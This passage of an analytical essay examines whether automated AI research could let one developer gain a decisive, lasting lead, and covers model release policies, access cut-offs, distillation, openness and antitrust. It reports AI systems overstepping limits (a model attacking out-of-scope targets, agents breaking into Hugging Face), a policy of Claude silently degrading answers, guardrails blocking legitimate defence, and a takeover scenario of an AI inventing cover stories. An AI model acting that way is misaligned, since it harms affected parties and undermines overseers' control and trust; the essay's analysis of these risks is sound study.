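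With invented values of 0.4 for s, 0.5 for a and 0.8 for c, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so AI contributes half of the total effect and progress still fizzles out. If AI became more useful for research and c rose to 1.4, the sum would be 1.1, and each improvement would speed up the next. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required more and more researchers.

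Cunningham and colleagues also express the threshold in points on Epoch AI's index. Each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from companies' reports of their engineers' gains that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, about a year of progress, 9 percent a point compounds to a 3.6-fold rise in productivity, and 15 percent to about an eightfold rise. Researchers could therefore become several times as productive without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

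This finding is provisional. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the loop is weaker than it looks. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold. The other inputs are also uncertain. They cite estimates that efficiency across the whole training process improves by between 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Their formula uses these as continuous growth rates, so the higher estimate makes the return to research 1.8 times as large as the lower one does, which is more than the factor of 1.7 between 9 and 15 percent.

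Cotra's argument also works if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Three months at ten times the pace would open the 37.5-point gap even if progress then slowed again. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of research much more than with others.

But this unevenness limits how large a spurt can be. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 units of computing power, and AI makes the first ten times as efficient but cannot improve the second. The total falls from 100 units to 5 + 50 = 55, so the developer gets about 1.8 times as much out of its chips. Even if the first process needed no computing power, the gain would be only twofold. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to improve nearly everything that takes up much computing power.

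Experiments are probably the hardest constraint. Researchers need chips to test their ideas for better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, while 90 percent went into experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a public model. A million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips as the human ones. They might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones, but nobody has yet measured how far good ideas can replace computing power. If they can't replace much of it, the advantage goes to the company with the most chips, which may not be the one that automated its research first.

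The same model also includes a slower loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which are used to produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens inside individual firms. The loop could lengthen a short lead even without an intelligence explosion, but it would take years, which would give rivals and governments time to respond.

The developers' own measurements show that they are automating research quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. It did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built what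 it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, a trade publication, people had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

AI could lead a much larger share of the work without speeding up research much if the remaining work, or the wait for chips, limits the pace. In that case, even a rise to 80 percent at Anthropic could make little difference. But if experiments and human judgment stopped holding the work back, research could speed up suddenly after a long period in which automation seemed to have little effect. The evidence so far supports the premise that AI speeds up AI research, but not yet that it does so "enormously".

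### Whether the gains would stay inside one company

Even very rapid acceleration would leave no one behind if all developers accelerated together. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, mostly in late 2008, which Yudkowsky's institute collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself until it is far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky defining "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

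Yudkowsky noted that technology has progressed at an accelerating rate although the human brains that produce it have hardly changed. He reasoned that if the products of research could improve the researcher, progress should either peter out or explode, and only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep it steady. He expected any explosion to happen in one place because AI programs of different designs cannot easily exchange what they have learned. Two programs that each see an apple form their own concepts of it, in what amount to different languages. An AI can alter its own code much more easily than it can sell the alteration to a differently built AI, so the gains build up in the AI that made them.

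Weeks earlier, at the start of the debate, Hanson had questioned whether a small team could pull ahead in this way. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help them build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant ideas are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

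Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller things it knows. He argued that if progress comes mainly from adding content, and developers share standards that let them exchange it, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project racing ahead. To race ahead, a lone project would need a rapid series of deep insights into architecture. Even twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, and Hanson doubted that this would be close to enough. He saw their main disagreement as one about locality, meaning whether growth stays in one place.

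Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Unequal resources, advantages that build on earlier wins and a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaks, shared standards, and supply ties and shareholdings between competitors narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. In 2026 the evidence on these factors is mixed. Google supplies and partly owns its competitor Anthropic, and developers' designs resemble one another, but the output of coding agents is already becoming an input to the next model.

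Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about locality. Language models learn from ordinary text and produce it, so one model can learn from another's answers without sharing its design, and no project has left the rest far behind. But he was much too dismissive about architecture. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, and developers have since made most of their progress in roughly that way. Yudkowsky underestimated the importance of computing power, as one reader points out in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Large numbers of chips are expensive and hard to hide, so an unknown project is unlikely to overtake everyone in a few weeks. Cotra's scenario does not require that, since her leader is one of the largest companies from the beginning. Events since 2008 have not tested the central disagreement,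 because people rather than AI have done most of the research.

Ideas could leak less once AIs do the research. At present, a company can give an idea away just by announcing a result. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, gives an example in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI presented its model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power per answer, and even this made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Employees also take ideas with them when they move to another company. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that such leaks would largely end when AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets well enough to pass them on and a human spy could not join a team of AIs in a data centre.

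The objection is strong for a company that has already automated everything. It is weaker for the first months of faster research, when the lead develops, because people would probably still be choosing the research directions and checking the results. Their knowledge would go out of date faster than it does now, but a rival who learned which approach had worked could skip the failed ones. To keep its full three-month lead, a leader would have to remove people from its research very early or restrict what they know.

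### Which advantages erode and which persist

A leader may also lose its advantage without any leak, because the others improve. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT compared developers that spend exponentially more each year with developers on a fixed budget. A fixed budget still buys more every year, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. On any test with a maximum score, the big spender approaches it first and the small one follows, so the gap widens for a time and then closes.

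*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, examines when this result holds. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap always shrinks to zero in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the effective computing power used in training (a few technical conditions apply). That function grows very slowly, since squaring C adds only a constant to it. Almost any unbounded measure that people care about grows faster, so the leader keeps its advantage on such measures.

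Two measures of the same models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a task has separate steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with an error rate of ε per step completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.693/ε steps. The following example uses invented error rates.

| Model | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
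|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget, early | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, early | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Small budget, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | about 69,300 steps |

The leader's advantage on the short task shrinks from almost nine percentage points to one, but its advantage in the length of task it can handle grows from about 620 steps to about 68,600. A customer who wants to hand over a year-long project therefore always has to pay for the best model, even though one with short tasks can soon stop. Epoch AI's index also has no maximum score, so a gap of 37.5 points need not close by itself. But for much ordinary work, those points may be worth almost nothing.

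Fogelson and colleagues assume that every developer benefits from better chips and algorithms. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the others improve more slowly, but on measures with an upper limit they eventually catch up as long as their progress does not stop. This does little to answer Cotra's argument, because the theorems concern only the long run. The gap may first widen for years, and a capability that others take ten years to match can decide a three-month conflict.

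Defence is also a contest between systems, so its success depends on their relative strength. In a common way of rating players, one with strength x beats one with strength y with probability x/(x + y). If a human chess champion has a strength of 1, a cheap chess program 4 and an expensive one 36, the cheap program beats the champion 80 percent of the time and the expensive one does so 97 percent of the time. If both programs become a hundred times as strong, those figures rise to 99.8 and 99.97 percent, so the two are almost equally good at beating the champion. But the expensive program still beats the cheap one 90 percent of the time. If computer security works like this, rivals' systems could be superhuman and still lose to the leader's.

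A gap in AI capability may not leave the weaker side defenceless. Attack and defence use partly different skills, as Fogelson and colleagues note, and a defender doesn't have to match the attacker at everything. Once a flaw is fixed, it stays fixed even if the attacker's AI improves, and a machine with no outside connection is hard for any AI to reach. The defender can also use less capable AI in large quantities. Cotra gives examples of how people may come to depend on AI for protection, but little evidence that a gap of any particular size would leave them defenceless. Of her five premises, this one perhaps has the least support.

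### From a research lead to the physical economy

A company that wants to dominate a country needs AI that is good at more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Research on algorithms suits AI well because a computer can often check quickly whether a change has worked. It takes longer to find out whether a weapon works or an argument has persuaded a parliament. AI research could therefore accelerate greatly while AI's broad capabilities lagged behind.

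If the broad capabilities did come, Davidson's essay for Forethought asks whether the leader could simply outgrow everyone else, with no need to attack anybody. With ordinary exponential growth it could not. Two economies that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size forever. But AI that can do all human work, including physical work, would let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and so on. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses the equation

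Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Let two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.1, so that they begin by growing 20 and 10 percent a year. After four years their outputs are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six to one. After 4.9 years they are 100 and 1.96, or 51 to one. At five years the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so it obviously stops being true before then, but the lead could be overwhelming by that time.

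Trade weakens the argument, because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States above that level, since Britain's share grew eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar shift would give the United States about 70 percent. It would then have to give up much of its trade, at least for a while, because no country makes everything it needs. He suspects a government might accept that if output were doubling every year or faster.

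Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. A German factory, for example, would use their AI to learn to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

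A single company would find such coordination easier than a country would, but it would start with far less physical capital. In Forethought's version, the company first gets a monopoly on frontier AI, for example by automating its research first and then buying up most of the chips. It then has nearly all the world's high-quality mental labour but hardly any factories, machines or vehicles, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about one year just after AI matches human workers. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He later added that a company would have much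 more capable AI by the time it tried this, which makes faster doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely, though surprisingly plausible.

If a company did get that far, it might keep its position permanently. Davidson points out that a leader could use a temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. Others might later match its technology, but the resources would already be taken.

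Cotra's company needs only weapons that governments cannot counter, which is much easier than owning half the world's machines. But making such weapons still involves materials, production and testing, and someone may notice. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Yudkowsky thought an intelligent enough AI could order a few proteins by mail and build its own tiny industry from them, inventing cover stories as needed. Hanson answered that taking over the world might take more than that, and that an AI which depends on distant factories will find it harder to build anything in secret. Nobody can say how much a far more intelligent system could do with a few proteins, but a three-month lead is very short for building anything that resembles present industry.

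The company would also need the government to leave it alone during that time, because the state could still arrest its executives and cut off its electricity. Davidson expects the company to lobby fiercely and make officials dependent on its services, but he grants that the government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it much more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise the AI companies first.

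## What a closed developer can keep from others

A three-month lead gives a company little advantage if rivals can rent its best model or copy it within weeks. A developer decides who may use its model, but has much less control over what others learn from the model's answers, from published research and from former employees.

### Degrees of release

Exclusive access, in which only a few people can use a capability that others cannot match, is a matter of degree.

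| Degree of release | Who can use the model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone with the hardware | Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
| Release with safeguards | Any customer, with some functions blocked | The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Release to chosen partners | Organisations that the developer selects | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
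| Internal deployment only | The developer's own staff and AI systems | The OpenAI model behind its mathematics manuscripts |

One model can belong in two rows. Axios reported in September 2026 that the public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of testers can use its full abilities. Astra is therefore a model for chosen partners for hacking and computer defence.

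Anthropic and OpenAI restricted these models mainly because they could be used to break into other people's computers. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Anthropic said its preview model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Anyone who learns of such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. A public release would have given the model to attackers and defenders at the same time. Anthropic instead gave it first to organisations that maintain widely used software, in a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could make repairs before attackers had anything comparable.

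Britain's AI Security Institute calls this interval "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer that keeps the weights can also watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

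OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level of its own safety framework. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A model can also overstep its instructions when its user means no harm. AISI tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on.

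News of a dangerous ability is also good advertising, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that developers publicize such abilities partly because they need investment. In this case the claims have independent support, since AISI counts the cyber capability improvements in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen.

Safeguards sometimes block legitimate users, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

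OpenAI gave outsiders even less access to its mathematics model. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, many of which a computer can verify, but could not give the model their own problems. A developer may keep a model internal because the model is dangerous or expensive to serve, or because the developer wants the advantage for itself, and outsiders can hardly tell which.

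### Refusal of access and bans on competing use

Refusing a competitor access to a model hurts it only to the extent that the model is better than the next best one available. The leading models are now close enough that the competitor can switch suppliers and lose little. If one model became much better than the rest, the competitor's product would be plainly worse than that of any firm with access. A software company with early access to a model like Mythos Preview could also fix security flaws in its products while its competitors' products stayed vulnerable.

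Firms that build on other companies' models are the most vulnerable to those companies restricting access. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own coding tools, and they could give those tools each new model a few weeks early or limit the computing power available to run their models for an independent tool. Even the threat of being refused access may lead customers to choose the tool that seems most likely to keep it.

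Developers also write bans on competition into their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 forbid customers to use output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The terms of Musk's xAI are similar to OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. A bank can still build a help desk on Claude under Anthropic's terms. But a general-purpose model competes with a lot of other software, so the seller has wide discretion to decide who is a competitor.

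Wired reported that Anthropic enforced its ban against OpenAI in August 2025, after OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said it would still allow comparisons and safety tests. It later adopted a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, but reversed it after researchers protested. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". The secrecy was probably the worst part, because customers who didn't know they were getting worse answers might blame their own work instead of going elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal.

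### Windsurf and Cursor

In spring 2025, when reports appeared that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion, Windsurf relied heavily on Claude. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

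Windsurf lost Anthropic as a main supplier because OpenAI was expected to buy the company. It had to look for capacity elsewhere and asked users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, reportedly because of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored access.

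Cursor, a larger coding tool, did change owners. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after such a change. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract permitted, and would provide no new models in the meantime.

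OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk admitted during his lawsuit that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI also said that more capable AI, Astra in particular, gave it a greater duty to make sure customers followed its terms.

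Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". In the same post, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5 percent. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, so the cut-off would have been more of a nuisance than a disaster for Cursor.

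Anthropic responded by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. It had not wanted to sell Claude to OpenAI through Windsurf, but it was willing to sell it to SpaceX, another competitor. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended that access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, so it has better access than before the dispute. OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. The companies did not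 disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, and they have said almost nothing about the protections.

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses from TechCrunch about the motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nothing confirms either guess. The notice may also have helped OpenAI bargain, since OpenAI gave way only after SpaceX had accepted conditions on outputs.

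### Distillation, published research and departing staff

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to answer similarly. The developer gains part of the stronger model's capability without doing most of the research behind it, but it does not get the weights and learns little about tasks that the stronger model refuses to do.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations against Chinese companies. It hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models.

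The replies from American industry were mostly about the ban. An association of start-ups opposed it, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, published an open letter against restrictions on open models. Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI, which had held back along with Anthropic, signed a day later, and by the end of the week the letter had 235 corporate signatories. A company can sign such a letter and still believe the accusations. The accusations are difficult to test from outside, partly because the public internet is now full of AI-written answers that any new model will learn from.

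Developers base their complaints on their terms of service because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, as @IT explains. A contract binds the customer who accepted it, so it does little against someone abroad using a false name. Musk's testimony shows that companies outside China also distil their competitors' models.

Published research has spread capability much further than distillation has. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. By 2023 all eight authors had left Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a developer there can protect its documents much better than its know-how. Developers now publish less about their methods, but their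 staff still change employers.

### How long exclusive access lasts

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough measure of how long a closed developer's advantage lasts. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. In an earlier edition of Epoch's comparison, the lag was three months and the gap was about 7 points.

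The lag in months and the gap in points do not quite match, because four months of progress at 15 points a year is only 5 points. This is probably because closed models have improved in jumps. The lag is the time since closed models first reached the level of the best open model. A jump widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

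Other estimates of the lag run from three to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December, and that its cyber capabilities matched those of a closed model from February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly, on which the lag is about seven months.

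In the summer of 2026, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model at the upper end of AISI's range. The two estimates rely on different tests, so they are only weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

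All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Many people who download an open model also cannot run it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published a configuration that uses at least 64 AI processors to serve it. The best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the leader on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of the capability that closed developers cannot keep to themselves therefore goes to companies and governments with data centres.

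An average lag can also conceal large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July 2026. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

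In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two strongest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would not have got the same results. The network also had no active defenders.

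Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far through the network as the leading models but failed completely at the hardest kind of exploit. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a developer distilling it few examples to learn from. If the explanation is right, safeguards and restricted release protect the most dangerous capabilities fairly well, while ordinary ones spread to other developers within months.

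Open weights also give customers an alternative when a developer refuses to serve them. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it will look into phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as a hedge for countries that could lose access to American models, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, but they find this hedge more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. Most of the best open models come from China, so the US government could block American companies from using many of them.

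### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom examined whether more openness would be desirable. He treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because a developer can be open about some and closed about others.

A company that alone has a useful technique can charge far more for it than it costs to supply, so fewer people benefit. Publishing the technique ends this monopoly. Publication also reduces the reward for inventing the technique, though companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want their work known. In the longer run, openness narrows the gap between developers' capabilities, so several of them are more likely to reach very advanced AI at about the same time. In that case, no single developer could easily use it to take control.

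But that closeness also makes a race more dangerous. A developer with a six-month lead can accept a three-month delay for a safety measure and still finish first, but with a one-month lead it has to choose between the measure and winning. Bostrom feared that openness about code and science could tighten the race at the worst time, so that nobody who accepted a delay for safety could win. He was more confident that openness about safety techniques and goals would be beneficial, because it can reduce the danger without helping rivals much in the race.

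Openness also makes misuse easier, because careless and hostile people get the technology too. Bostrom still expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial. That was easier to believe in 2017, when no published model could attack a company network on its own. The effects of most open models may still be mostly beneficial, but a developer can no longer assume this.

His conclusions depend heavily on timing. A method published many years before the decisive stage speeds up everyone's work and will probably be common knowledge by then. A leader that publishes its weights a few months before that stage gives away most of its lead. A developer could also be open early and closed late, as Sutskever suggested to Musk in 2016. Rivals would benefit from the early work, but the leader could still pull away at the end. The value of speed depends on whose interests count. People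 alive today may gain a lot from AI that arrives sooner, for example through cures for their diseases, while for later generations it matters much more that the transition goes well.

Bostrom's argument implies that secrecy could give developers more time to work on safety, but so far it has given them little. The leading closed developers keep their weights secret, yet their models are so close in capability that none stays in first place for long. If research sped up tenfold, however, the current four-month gap between open and closed models would amount to 50 points of progress (150 × 4/12). Publishing the leader's weights might then be one of the few ways to prevent a monopoly, and it would also give everyone else a system far more capable than any that now exists.

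## How law, governments and companies decide who is a rival

A developer that withholds its best model from competitors, or forbids customers to build competing products, has to decide who its competitors are. Courts face the same question when they judge whether a company has a monopoly, and so do governments that believe their country is in a race. Their answers differ, and those answers affect what developers build and how carefully they build it.

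### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

A *relative payoff* is a measure of success that counts a rival's loss as a gain. In its simplest form,

U = own gain − w × rival's gain,

where w is the weight on the rival's result. At w = 0 the rival does not matter. At w = 1 only the difference between the two counts.

Suppose a company can choose between two plans. Plan A, perhaps a shared technical standard, gives the company 10 and its rival 10. Plan B, a closed system that works only with the company's own products, gives it 6 and the rival nothing. If the company subtracts w times its rival's gain from its own, plan A is worth 10 − 10w and plan B is worth 6. When w exceeds 0.4, the company prefers plan B, giving up 4 of its own gain to deprive its rival of 10.

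A company can choose plan B without malice, because a rival's profit this year pays for the rival's model next year. If every dollar the rival earns now will cost the company 50 cents later, w is 0.5 and plan B is an ordinary investment. A state that fears a war may reason the same way about an adversary's economy.

The weight w applies only to parties the company regards as rivals. Suppose the other party is a laboratory in the same country, and the two plans stay the same throughout. If the company sees the laboratory as a competitor and w is 0.5, plan A is worth 5 and the company chooses plan B. If the company counts only foreign laboratories as rivals, w is zero and plan A is worth 10. The company might even welcome the laboratory's success as good for the national industry. If w is then −0.2, plan A is worth 12.

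When a company has more than one rival, harming one helps the others. If the others pick up half of the 10 that the first rival loses, plan B hurts the company's rivals by only 5 in total and is worth choosing only when the weight w exceeds 0.8. Harming a rival therefore makes most sense when there are only two sides. Anyone who tells an AI agent to beat a competitor also sets a weight of this kind, usually without thinking about the number.

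### The 5 percent test

American competition law puts products in the same market if enough customers would swap one for the other. The leading way to check is the hypothetical monopolist test, which Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia explains with pencils in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). In his example, one firm makes all the pencils. If it would earn the most by charging about 5 percent more than the competitive price, pencils are their own market. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to pens, the market includes pens too.

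The number of customers the monopolist can lose and still profit from a price rise depends on what it costs to serve them. Suppose one firm owned every chatbot, charged $20 a month and spent $10 a month on each subscriber. It would make $1,000 a month from a hundred subscribers. At $21 it would make $11 on each, so its total profit would rise if no more than nine of them left. If serving a subscriber cost only $2, the limit would be five.

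Many chatbots and social networks are free, so a test based on a 5 percent price increase doesn't work for them. Courts can instead ask whether a monopolist would make the product about 5 percent worse than it would be under competition, for example by adding advertisements. Nobody can observe this directly, so judges rely on evidence about what people do when a product becomes more expensive, gets worse or disappears.

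### How Meta's market grew

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020, claiming that the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC limited this market to apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, namely Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app named MeWe. It excluded TikTok and YouTube, which it classed as entertainment. Judge James Boasberg rejected this market definition on 18 November 2025 (date from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell).

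By then, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos. In an experiment with 6,000 participants, John List, an economist who testified for Meta, paid people $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their use by about two-thirds. List then divided each other app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the experiment. For people paid to cut their Instagram use, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube and 2.1 for Snapchat. The FTC had included Snapchat in its market but left out TikTok and YouTube, which were both stronger substitutes by this measure.

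Meta paid for that evidence, but other events supported the same conclusion. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 or 72 percent more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure. Boasberg conceded that an outage is not a 5 percent price increase. He relied on the evidence anyway, because it was all consistent and the FTC had no substitution data of its own.

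Meta had about 30 percent of the time users spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and 54 percent if YouTube was excluded, according to the FTC's expert. Neither share is close to the 70 to 80 percent that lower courts generally require for a monopoly. Judge Boasberg acknowledged that the method is crude, because an app is either in the market or out of it, while real competition is a matter of degree.

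The case also shows how a company's choice of rival can change its product. Meta decided that TikTok was a serious threat and rebuilt its apps around Reels, a feed of short videos by strangers. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Instagram became much more like TikTok and so a closer substitute for it, which gave the court another reason to put the two apps in one market. If Meta had regarded Snapchat as its main rival, it might have spent the money on tools for friends instead.

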